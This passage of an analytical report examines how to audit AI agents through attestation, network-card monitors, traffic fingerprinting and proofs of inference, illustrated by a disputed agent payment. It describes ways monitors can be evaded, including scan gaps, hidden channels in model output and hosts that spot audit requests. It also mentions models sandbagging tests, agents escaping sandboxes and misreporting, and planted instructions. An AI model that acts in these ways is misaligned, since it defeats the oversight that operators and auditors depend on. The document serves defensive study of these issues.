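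TRACE is still immature. AgenTrust calls the gateway a developer preview and warns that updates before version 1.0 may break compatibility. In version 0.3.0, the quick-start settings could expose a gateway with no password to every network the computer was connected to; the project fixed this in 0.4.0. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* (2026) reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE in ten weeks. That is a poor measure of how many companies use it, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

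*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) gives the most useful account of the limits. Siddique is OPAQUE's chief platform officer. By July, the project had tested its verifier on genuine reports from AMD and Intel hardware, but not on the TPM route. The records cover only the gateway. They show which tools the agent called, which rules were loaded, and the decisions made under those rules, but not what happened inside the tools. Siddique also says that attestation can't show that the rules were the right ones, and that it assumes the attacker doesn't physically possess the machine.

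In Poireault's report, OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says that general adoption of TRACE would let people prove what AI agents "actually did". Siddique's description supports a narrower claim, because a gateway record could not show what an agent did without going through the gateway. A tool that falsely reported success, like Holmwood's decoy, would also still appear in the record as a successful call.

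Other designs try to cover the tool's end of the connection. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, describes Omega, which requires attestation on an agent's connections to tools and to other agents, and AttestMCP, which adds attestation and message authentication to MCP itself. The survey reports that impersonating a tool server was trivially easy in one benchmark when such checks were absent. Attesting the tool would expose a fake server, but not a bug in the real one.

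In Siddique's proposed model, anyone could produce the evidence for free, while the authority that vouches for it at scale would be a business. Siddique acknowledges that this could concentrate power again, and that a format tends to drift towards the needs of its largest implementer if that company governs it in practice.

### The weights of a hosted model

The example record gives a hash for the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't publish those weights, so a company that uses the model over a network can't compute the hash. It could copy a hash that Anthropic supplied, but the record would then contain only Anthropic's claim about the model.

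A provider can sign that claim. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) describes signed statements that a particular model has a particular hash. Signing one would make it harder for a provider to give a different hash later, but the statement would not show which model was on the server when it answered the purchasing agent.

An Internet-Draft by Sharif lists the silent substitution of a weaker model among the risks of hosted AI. It proposes binding a signing key to each deployed copy of a model and signing every output with it. This would be hardware evidence only if the provider ran the model in a TEE, where measured software created the key and hashed the weights as it loaded them. The manufacturer's harness could then store the provider's signed reply in its own attested log, and an auditor would check two machines instead of one.

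Without the model provider's cooperation, an operator can prove less. Jin and colleagues tested an agent that ran in a TEE but used GPT-5.1 over the network. They explain that the measured software could check the provider's certificate to show that the agent had contacted the genuine service, but that the verifier must decide whether to believe the service ran the advertised model. An operator that runs a downloadable model in its own TEE avoids this problem because measured software can hash the model file.

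### Attested evaluations

An approved model's hash is more informative if it also leads to a test result. A company might claim that its model passed a safety test and then deploy another one, by mistake or on purpose. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use output binding to connect the test, the model and its later answers. Their design is for a developer who won't reveal the weights and an auditor who won't reveal the test questions:

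1. A TEE starts with published software, and both parties check its quote.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The TEE hashes both, runs the test and releases only an overall score.
4. It puts the hashes and the score in a quote, and publishes the quote in a transparency log.
5. When a customer uses the model later, the TEE hashes the weights it receives and stops if they are not the audited ones.
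6. The customer gets a quote with each reply that covers the model, the prompt, the reply and the score.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to four bits per weight. It used Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. They compared the enclave with the same processor cores outside an enclave, a machine of the same price, and a GPU running the uncompressed model.

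| | Enclave | Same cores | Same price | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but its own figures give that ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The ratio for the enclave is about 48. The isolation itself accounts for little of this, since it slowed the model by only about 10%. The enclave also needed a larger machine, which roughly doubled the price, and the lack of a GPU accounts for the rest. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference.

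The prototype tested a compressed copy of a model, and the full-size model may behave differently. The design can prove that a copy came from a given original, but not that the two would give the same answers. The test also covers only a model answering prompts, so a similar test of the purchasing agent would have to include its harness and tools. If a model deliberately underperformed in the test, its score would be misleading even though the quote was genuine.

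Everyone also has to trust the maker of the TEE, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit separately on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which result to believe. This makes a false score less likely to deceive everyone, but it gives an attacker more chances to steal the model, since breaking any one TEE would be enough.

### Newer measurements

GPUs with confidential modes have removed most of that overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that NVIDIA's H100 lost 4% to 8% of its throughput in this mode. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found a loss of about 1% to 3% with the right configuration, but 30% to 40% with standard software settings. The B200 study comes from Confidential.ai, a company in this field, although its figure for standard settings is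 unfavorable to the technology.

The relative overhead depends on how much work the GPU does at once. *EnclaveX* found that, on NVIDIA's H200, the overhead is high for short inputs and small batches and falls as they grow, because encrypting the traffic to the GPU then takes a smaller share of the time. A manufacturer that processed one invoice at a time on its own GPU would therefore probably see a larger relative slowdown than a provider that batches requests from many customers.

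Jin and colleagues ran a whole agent, the open-source OpenClaw, in a Nitro Enclave behind a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs and outputs. Each reply came with a quote that covered the guardrail's code, the user's message and the reply. Generating the replies and running the guardrail took 25% to 38% longer than outside the enclave. Checking a quote took about 5 milliseconds.

The enclave needed a machine costing 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times the price of a typical machine that could run the agent without an enclave. The difference is about $130 a month, a small sum for a company whose agent makes payments of 48,000 euros.

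In 210 trials, the verifier caught every change that Jin and colleagues made to the guardrail's code, the quote or the reply, but the trials didn't include a serious attack on the enclave. The quote also doesn't cover the agent, which the developer loads after the measurement to keep it private. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail. An audit of the purchasing agent would require the measured software to include the harness.

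Attestation can also delay an agent's start. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports that its system, Omega, took 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent. Each input or output then added about 200 milliseconds. Reusing earlier reports can avoid much of this delay but makes the evidence less fresh.

### A bound record of the disputed payment

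Suppose the manufacturer had run its harness in a closed virtual machine, with a signing key created inside that machine. Suppose also that the harness had signed every tool call with that key, hashed every document it received, and sent the insurer an hourly attestation quote containing the log's top hash and entry count.

An employee who forged the PDF a few days later could not insert it into the log, because the insurer would already hold the top hash for that hour. If someone had replaced the harness before it started, the replacement's measurement would have differed and the verifier would have rejected its key, leaving the manufacturer with no valid record of the payment. The same would happen if someone had disabled the check on new bank accounts, provided the measured software hashed its settings.

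If a person had used the agent's credentials to make a payment, the bank's statement would show a payment with no matching entry in the log. The number of entries would show whether the manufacturer had withheld an entry. The bank could prevent such use of the credentials by requiring each payment request to be signed with the attested key, since a stolen API key would then not be enough.

The earlier change to the supplier's bank details happened in the manufacturer's database, where no outside company could see it. A change by the agent would leave a signed entry, but a manual change by an administrator would not, so a missing entry would give the auditor reason to suspect a person.

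The evidence about the model would depend on where it ran. If it ran in the manufacturer's own TEE, the hash of its weights could show whether it was the approved one. If a provider hosted it without attestation, the record could show only that the harness had requested the approved model from the genuine service.

If all the checks succeeded and the log contained the PDF's hash followed by the payment, that would be strong evidence that the approved harness had read this PDF and then paid the new account. The insurer would still have to find out whether an outsider or an employee of the manufacturer sent the PDF.

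## Can a separate device record what an agent does from outside?

In the bound record of the disputed payment, every entry would still come from the harness. An attacker who took control of the harness after it started could sign false entries, and the log might miss anything the agent did by another route. A second group of proposals therefore puts the recorder on its own processor or on the network cable, so that the record doesn't depend on the agent's machine to report its own activity.

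### Monitors beneath and beside the operating system

Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003) described a trade-off between visibility and resistance to attack in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*. Intrusion detection software inside a machine can observe almost everything, but an intruder who takes over the machine can switch it off. A monitor on the network is much harder to attack but can observe little of what happens inside the machine. As a compromise, they ran the suspect system in a virtual machine and put the monitor in the hypervisor beneath it. The monitor could then read the virtual machine's memory, while the software inside had no ordinary way to reach the monitor.

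That monitor still shared a computer with the system it watched. In *Copilot*, Petroni and colleagues (2004) put their monitor on separate hardware, an expansion card with its own processor that read the computer's main memory without help from the operating system. The card hashed parts of the kernel that should never change, such as its code, and reported any difference to another computer over its own connection. In tests it detected 12 real rootkits, each within 30 seconds of installation, and slowed the computer by less than 1%.

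Current products still use this approach. NVIDIA documents a program that runs on a network card and hashes the read-only memory of a chosen process and its libraries. Such a monitor could detect whether someone had altered the purchasing agent's harness in memory, which a launch measurement can't do. But a planted instruction can cause a payment without altering any code, so an audit also needs a monitor that can interpret what it reads.

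### From bytes to events

A device outside the operating system reads bytes and has to infer what they mean. Researchers call this the semantic gap. An Intel or AMD processor stores the number 48,000 as the four bytes 80 BB 00 00 (in hexadecimal), with the least significant byte first. Reading them in the opposite order gives 2,159,738,880. Even when read in the right order, the bytes don't show whether they are a sum in euros, the length of a file or part of a picture. The device needs a map of where the software keeps each kind of data.

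NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* explains how a current product bridges this gap. Argus runs on a network card and monitors the server that contains it:

1. It identifies the version of the Linux kernel on the server and selects a map for that version.
2. It reads selected regions of the server's memory directly, without installing any software on the server.
3. It decodes the bytes into processes, open files, network connections and other activity.
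4. It compares this activity with a set of rules, reports what matches and discards the rest.
5. It waits for a set time and scans again.

Because its map covers the operating system, Argus can report that a program started, which file it opened and which address it contacted, but it can't report that the agent changed a supplier's bank details, because it has no map of the harness's own data.

Scanning at intervals can also miss anything that starts and ends between two scans. The map works only if the kernel keeps its data in the expected places. An operator who controls the kernel could in principle keep the data elsewhere, and the device would then decode misleading data.

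### What OpenShell does on the server

Argus is part of the Open Agent Safety Platform, which NVIDIA launched on 28 September 2026. In its launch post, NVIDIA (2026) cites recent cases in which agents escaped their test environments and some misreported what they had done. It concludes that agents need independent security controls. The platform combines OpenShell, which runs on the agent's server, with Sentry, which runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a network card with its own processor cores and memory.

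In a later post, NVIDIA (2026) lists OpenShell's four components. A sandbox restricts the files and processes available to the agent. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks outgoing requests against the rules and controls access to credentials. A gateway manages the sandboxes and their rules, and a "policy prover" checks mathematically that the rules never allow more than a limit the organisation has set.

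According to NVIDIA's documentation, the agent receives only placeholders for credentials, and OpenShell substitutes the real ones when a request goes to an authorised destination. If the agent leaked its placeholder for the bank's API key, a thief therefore couldn't have used it to make the disputed payment from another computer.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell* product pages say the logs record every decision to allow or refuse a request, with the destination, the program and the reason. These details would show that the harness had contacted the bank, but not which account it had paid.

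OpenShell keeps its rules and supervisor out of the agent's reach, but the manufacturer's administrator, who operates the server, could presumably replace OpenShell or rewrite its log. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Sentry is optional, so a company can say it uses the platform and still have only software logs.

### What Sentry does on the network card

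NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry as an independent safeguard that remains trustworthy when the server isn't. It combines Argus with DOCA Tower, a gateway for the agent's network traffic. In NVIDIA's reference design, the card sits on the server's only path to the model, so all traffic between the agent and the model must pass through the gateway.

| Component | Location | What it can observe | What it can miss |
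|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | The agent's server | Requests that it allows or refuses | Activity outside the sandbox |
| Tower | The network card | The agent's traffic to models, tools and data | Actions that stay inside the server |
| Argus | The network card | Processes, files, connections and some typed commands | The meaning of the agent's data, and events between scans |

In Holmwood's test of an altered harness, only the operating system's record showed the command that actually ran. Argus collects the same kind of information, including each program's full command line, but from outside, so an intruder can't defeat it just by switching off the server's event recording.

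Argus can also raise an alert when a program or library differs from the one in the original container image, the package the company installed its software from. This would catch a compiled harness that someone had swapped. But many harnesses are scripts run by a general interpreter, whose hash stays the same when the script changes. An auditor would then have to rely on the hash of the whole container image, which Argus also reports, or on alerts about edited files.

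Argus also supports only Linux, records typed commands only from the Bash shell, and covers only connections that use TCP, the most common internet transport protocol. It covers only up to a set number of processes and files, though it reports when it reaches either limit.

Some traffic may bypass the card. WWT, a technology supplier, notes that traffic on InfiniBand, a fast network that connects machines for training, doesn't pass through BlueField-4, though Argus can still report some details that it reads from memory. This is unlikely to matter when auditing a purchasing agent, but it could when auditing a large AI cluster.

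Reading memory from outside also conflicts with the isolated virtual machines that attestation often relies on. TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of these machines, and the network card normally has no key, so Argus would presumably read only encrypted data. The manufacturer might therefore have to choose between a harness that its administrator can't read and one that an outside device can inspect.

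### Encrypted traffic

Most of an agent's network traffic uses TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web connections. A device that only copied this traffic could record which addresses the server contacted, when, and how much data it exchanged, but it could not read the contents, such as the account number in a payment request.

According to the AI-generated summary accompanying NVIDIA's post on Sentry, Tower "terminates TLS". A proxy that does this usually acts as the endpoint of the agent's encrypted connection, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the destination. The agent's software has to accept the proxy's certificate in place of the bank's, so someone must configure the agent's server to trust it.

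This makes the contents available to record, but it also lets the card alter a request before passing it to the bank. A breach of the card could expose every prompt and credential that crosses it. Key binding would reduce the risk of alteration, because the bank could check the attested harness's signature on each payment request. The card still could not read messages that software encrypts before sending them over the TLS connection.

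The edition of NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* that describes the kernel maps lists command-line arguments and typed commands among the things Argus reports, and either could contain an account number or a password. This is hard to reconcile with another edition, which says that Argus doesn't violate privacy because it extracts information only from kernel structures.

### NVIDIA's claims and the card's administrator

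One edition of NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* says Argus provides a "ground-truth view" of what a program does. NVIDIA also says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds and validate that it operates according to its "designed intent". The last claim is the least convincing, because a payment that follows a planted instruction may use the approved program, the right credentials and a permitted address. The card would then have to detect the problem from the text alone.

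Mascellino attributes the claims about the platform's capabilities to NVIDIA and mentions no independent test. The outside measurements NVIDIA cites come from CoreWeave, a cloud company, and concern speed. CoreWeave found, for example, that sandboxes started more than three times as fast on NVIDIA's processor as on a leading competitor's. These measurements don't show how many forbidden actions Sentry would miss, or how often it would stop an agent that had done nothing wrong.

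NVIDIA has a commercial reason to promote this arrangement. Vellante (2026), in *Nvidia's scale-in play*, argues that it gives the company a larger role in defining how AI data centres operate. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, points out that NVIDIA's software has had security flaws. In 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw that let programs escape their containers. Kerravala warns that such a flaw becomes a risk for the whole industry when the same code runs beneath nearly every AI workload.

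For an audit of the operator, who administers the card matters even more. The administrator decides which types of events Argus records, which programs count as approved and how many old log files to keep. Argus can send copies of its reports to another machine, but this is off by default. NVIDIA calls Sentry's records tamper-evident, but Argus's message format has no field for a signature or for the hash of the previous message. That protection would therefore have to come from another part of the system. Even a protected log would not reveal an event that the administrator had told the card not to record.

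If the server is rented, the cloud company would normally administer the card. NVIDIA says that tenants cannot access the management functions of a related BlueField system. If the manufacturer owns the server, it probably administers the card as well. Sentry could still help the manufacturer investigate a dishonest employee who had access to the server but not to the card. It would do much less to persuade the supplier that the manufacturer itself was telling the truth.

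### Hashing all the traffic of a data centre

Some disputes leave no vendor or administrator that both sides would trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, consider rival states that have agreed to limit their AI work. One side runs a data centre, and the other wants to check that it does no undeclared work there. Their design, published in April 2026, works like this:

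1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through a gateway device.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each packet's header in which the operator could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one.
3. It hashes the contents in groups of packets and sends the auditor only the hashes.
4. The operator stores the contents.
5. The auditor later picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to send the matching contents to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the auditor.

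The operator keeps an index of which parts of the model's replies each hash covers, so that it can reproduce the exact packets when the auditor challenges a hash. In the paper's example, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token of a reply. If the first reply has 120 tokens and the second has 70, the first hash covers the whole first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second.

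The auditor already holds the hashes before choosing among them, and the operator can't predict the choice. As in Crosby and Wallach's tamper-evident log, this exposes later rewriting of the record, but here the hashes cover everything on the wire, including traffic that no software logged.

The gateway normally sits after the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. If the traffic is still encrypted when it reaches the gateway, the device hashes the encrypted version, and the operator has to keep the keys along with the contents.

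### Splitters and shared coin flips

The auditor doesn't want to rely on the operator's chip to compute the hashes, but the operator worries that the auditor's chip could leak customer data. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre into two copies. A splitter has no processor or software, so both sides can inspect it.

Neither the auditor nor the operator has to trust the other's processor. The auditor relies on the processor that computes the hashes. A splitter on its output gives the operator a copy of everything it sends, and the operator can recompute the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving. The hashes then pass through a device that the operator relies on, which evens out their timing so that the auditor's processor can't signal through the gaps between them. A second splitter lets the auditor's processor check that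 this device hasn't changed the hashes.

The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite parts of the packets, and anyone who chose them alone could hide a message in them. The operator and the auditor therefore each choose a number and commit to it before either reveals theirs. They then combine the numbers by writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. If the operator chose 1011 and the auditor chose 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed before learning the other's choice.

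### Storage and cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for one year in a data centre with 100,000 GPUs. They deliberately assume a wasteful case in which every token travels in its own packet and gets its own hash.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 100,000 GPUs at 2,000 tokens each | 200 million |
| Hashes per year | One per token | 6.3 million billion |
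| Auditor's storage | 32 bytes per hash | 200 petabytes |
| Operator's storage | 200 bytes per token | 1,260 petabytes |
| Operator's disks | 45,000 disks of 28 terabytes, at 500 euros each | About 22.5 million euros |

They put this at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The figure covers only the disks for one copy of the contents, not the machines, electricity or spare copies a real archive would need. At the same price, the auditor's disks would add about 3.6 million euros. But hashing 100 packets at a time would cut the auditor's storage to 2 petabytes, and combining tokens in packets would reduce the operator's share.

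Larger groups also protect confidentiality. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the auditor could hash every possibility and find the one that matched. With 100 packets per hash, there are far too many combinations to try. But larger groups also require the facility to repeat more work for each challenge.

### Gaps in the data-centre design

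The scheme depends on physical monitoring. If the operator had another cable or a hidden radio link, the auditor's hashes would be correct but incomplete. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem, and the problem of undeclared data centres, to others. The operator must also keep the contents for as long as the agreement requires, because a hash cannot show what happened without the data it was computed from.

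Even with perfect monitoring, the device only makes it harder to send out the results of hidden computing, and doesn't detect the computing directly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could still hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token of a model's output. In the worst case, with 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Closing this gap depends on re-running the recorded inference exactly.

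Nobody has yet built the device, and Cankaya and colleagues call the proposal "conceptual for now". Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. The components are less speculative, since Deutsche Börse, which runs the German stock exchange, already uses dozens of network taps to timestamp trading traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively little spent on parts.

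### Low-trust compute and false alarms

Proposals for "low-trust compute" extend the same idea from recording traffic to checking it. They would put taps around groups of a few hundred AI chips and let each side run its own checking computers in a guarded facility, where the two sets of results must agree. They rely on random sampling, because checking everything would cost too much. If a share p of the records is false and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

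1 − (1 − p)^n

If one record in 1,000 is false, an auditor who checks 3,000 records at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. That chance doesn't depend on how many records the data centre produces, so sampling works even for a very large data centre.

The main objection is that an auditor can't tell from a mismatch what caused it. A check may fail because of cheating, a damaged disk or a mistake in the checking software. Suppose one honest record in 10,000 fails because of a fault like the last two. By the same formula, 3,000 checks at a completely honest data centre would have a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The agreement will soon collapse if the auditor treats every alarm as cheating, but if the auditor accepts malfunction as an excuse, a cheat can use it too. That excuse would often be plausible, because Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a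 cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day.

Larger samples help if both sides have measured the normal error rate beforehand. In 30,000 checks, errors alone would cause about three mismatches, while cheating on one record in 1,000 would add about 30. But an operator that cheated on one record in 100,000 would be hard to distinguish from an honest operator with slightly unreliable disks. So the two sides also need to agree in advance how much more the operator must disclose after a mismatch, and how investigators would distinguish error from intent.

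### How the two observers compare

| | Sentry | Traffic fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the observer | The owner of the server, often a cloud company | Each side has processors that it relies on, and both can inspect the splitters |
| Content of the record | The agent's traffic and activity on its server | Hashes of all traffic across the boundary |
| Main gaps | Events between scans, traffic that bypasses the card, and anything the administrator excludes | Everything inside the boundary, and any unmonitored way out |
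| Whom it could convince | People who trust NVIDIA and the card's administrator | Possibly even a rival, if the physical monitoring works |
| Status | A product without published evidence of how well it detects misconduct | A design that nobody has built |

Sentry's record is much more detailed, and a company that wants to catch its own misbehaving agents would probably learn more from it. Traffic fingerprinting omits that detail to produce a record that an opponent would find credible. For a dispute between companies, a sensible compromise might be for a cloud company or the insurer to administer the network card. The supplier would still have to trust NVIDIA, but no longer the manufacturer.

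### Two outside records of the disputed payment

Suppose that the insurer had administered a BlueField-4 card in the manufacturer's server, and that Sentry worked as NVIDIA describes and kept the contents of the traffic. If a planted instruction caused the payment, the card's record should contain a request sending the PDF's text to the model, a reply calling for the payment, and then the request to the bank. If someone had swapped the harness, Argus should have reported an unfamiliar program or container image. If an employee had used the agent's credentials on the same server, a browser or a script would probably have made the connection to the bank. A payment from any other computer would appear on the bank's statement but not in the card's record.

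The card would be less useful for the earlier change to the supplier's bank details. If an administrator made that change on a separate database server, the card in the agent's server would have no record of it. A card in the database server might show that a file had changed, and perhaps who was logged in, but not which supplier's details had changed.

Fingerprinting could also work on a smaller scale, with taps on the manufacturer's internet connection and the insurer holding the hashes. The manufacturer could then prove that the email with the PDF had arrived before the payment, and an employee who invented the PDF afterwards could not add it to that day's traffic. But staff and agents share the connection, so the auditor would have to tell their traffic apart by its contents, for example by looking for a request to the model just before the payment. The taps would also miss the change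 to the database, because it would not have crossed the connection.

The manufacturer would also have to produce the contents. If it said it had lost them, the hashes would show only that some data had crossed the connection at that time. The contract could let the insurer refuse to pay when the manufacturer can't answer a challenge.

Taps at the model provider's data centre could confirm that the provider received a request containing the PDF's text and sent back a reply calling for the payment, even if the provider wanted to deny this for fear of liability. They would not show which model wrote the reply.

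## Can an agent's work be checked without trusting a chip?

Someone with a copy of the approved model's weights can check whether that model wrote a reply by running it again on the same input and comparing the results. Using cryptography, the provider can instead prove that a particular model produced the reply, or the operator can prove that a particular web service sent it.

### Why the same prompt can give different replies

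An accountable virtual machine can replay the manufacturer's harness exactly, but repeating a model's reply is harder. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software around it usually picks among the high-scoring tokens partly at random. A starting number called the seed determines the random numbers, so recording it removes this source of variation.

Rounding causes the rest. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. On a GPU, the order depends partly on how many requests it is processing at once, so other customers' traffic can slightly change a token's score. If two tokens nearly tie, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply continues from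 different text.

*MarginGate* (2026) found that changing only the number of requests processed together altered about 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens, depending on the model and the task. At a rate of 0.5%, only about 22% of 300-token replies would come out identical.

Software can keep the order of the additions constant. *CoRun* (2026) does this by padding the work to a fixed shape. In its test, three models gave the same tokens for 32 prompts whether each prompt ran alone or in a batch of 32, although no reply had more than eight tokens. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the model generate tokens at normal speed, then checks them with a fixed procedure and rolls back if they differ. With such methods, an auditor who uses the same software and type of GPU as the provider only has to compare two texts. But providers often use their own software and several types of GPU, and an auditor then has to decide how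 much difference rounding can explain.

### Comparing a reply with a reference run

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, designed a check that tolerates rounding but little else. It relies on a common sampling method, in which the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total:

1. The provider records the prompt, the reply and the seed.
2. The auditor feeds the prompt and the reply into a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the scores at every position, which is often three to five times faster than generating the reply.
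3. The auditor uses the seed to recreate the random numbers and finds the token that should have won at each position.
4. The auditor measures the gap between that token's total and the total of the token the provider returned, then averages the gaps over many tokens.

In a toy example, the purchasing agent's model has three possible next words.

| Word | Score | Random number | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
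| Ask | 1.81 | 0.50 | 2.31 | 0 |
| Pay | 2.00 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 0.01 |
| Stop | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.71 |

An honest provider might return "pay", because a tiny rounding difference could reverse the first two totals, but rounding could not explain "stop". A dishonest provider could therefore choose between "ask" and "pay" without raising suspicion. The provider also must not choose the seed, or it could try seeds until one produced the reply it wanted.

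Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They generated about a million tokens with each model in each of nine configurations, and over 98% of tokens matched the reference run exactly. They measured detection with false alarms limited to at most 1% of honest batches. With the two smaller models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed or a model compressed to four bits per weight almost every time. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory to eight bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With the largest model, the basic check could not reliably detect a small increase in randomness when the honest runs came from several types of GPU, but it could when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider.

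A payment request might be only 100 tokens long, so one reply may not be enough to detect a slightly compressed model. A forged reply should be easier to catch. If someone had changed the account number in the reply, the model would probably have given the false digits very low scores.

A second version of the check compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal values, which the provider has to save while running the model. Two tokens were enough to detect four-bit compression of the model. The snapshots show that the provider ran the right model over the text, but not that the model wrote the text, because a provider could invent a reply and then compute genuine snapshots for it.

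*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that a related rule from 2025, which sorts tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous, raises alarms on harmless traffic and misses one type of attack.

Both of Karvonen and colleagues' checks need the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on a closed model. With an open model that another company hosts, a customer can turn off random sampling and compare the replies with those from its own copy. This can catch honest mistakes, which happen. Some companies hosting the open model Kimi K2 reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version on coarse measures of how it called tools. But a dishonest host could recognise requests with random sampling turned off and use the proper model only for those.

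### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof convinces an auditor that a computation followed stated rules without revealing its private inputs, such as a model's weights. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the building blocks, which fit together roughly like this:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later.
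2. It runs the model and expresses every step as equations over whole numbers. For functions that are awkward to express this way, it uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs.
3. It also commits to the intermediate values.
4. Random challenges test the equations in bulk. For a sum of about a million terms, this takes 20 short rounds, and a false total has almost no chance of surviving them.
5. Anyone with the commitment can check the finished proof.

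The provider usually computes the challenges by hashing its own commitments, so it can't pick convenient ones and the proof needs no conversation.

Proving takes far longer than running the model because the provider has to account for every intermediate value, using exact arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for. However, proving time has fallen quickly. The speeds in the table come from different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

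| System | Model | Tokens per second | Coverage of one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | One pass over 2,048 tokens |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, with 124 million parameters | Up to 2.9 | A whole generated reply |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters | 44 | A whole reply, including the random sampling |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111, in batches | By default, one token after a passage of up to 1,024 |

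In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens on one GPU in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Proving every step of an agent's run would be slow, but a provider could keep the prompts, replies and seeds and prove only the steps that someone disputes. A cost of a few cents is negligible compared with a payment of 48,000 euros.

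Sable achieves exact results by replacing the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so the provider would have to serve the modified model to its customers. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, which suggests that many of the differences do little harm. Each proof is about 140 megabytes and isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights.

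FlashProve, introduced in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), does hide the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg, whose system competes with it, notes that it doesn't check random sampling and that a truncated reply passes as a shorter one. Truncation could remove a condition from a payment instruction. If a provider cut "pay the new account once a manager approves" to "pay the new account", the remaining words would still be the model's own. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than whether the model ranked that token first.

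*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove replies from a provider's normal service without changing the service's arithmetic or revealing the model's weights. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, so this approach is much further from practical use.

Checking only part of the computation takes much less time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals only those on a path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that proves a sample of the model's layers, and its largest test was a single run with a 70-billion-parameter model. If a provider altered one of a model's 80 layers and the auditor checked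 eight at random, the auditor would have a 10% chance of catching the change. Swapping the whole model should be much easier to detect because nearly every layer would be wrong.

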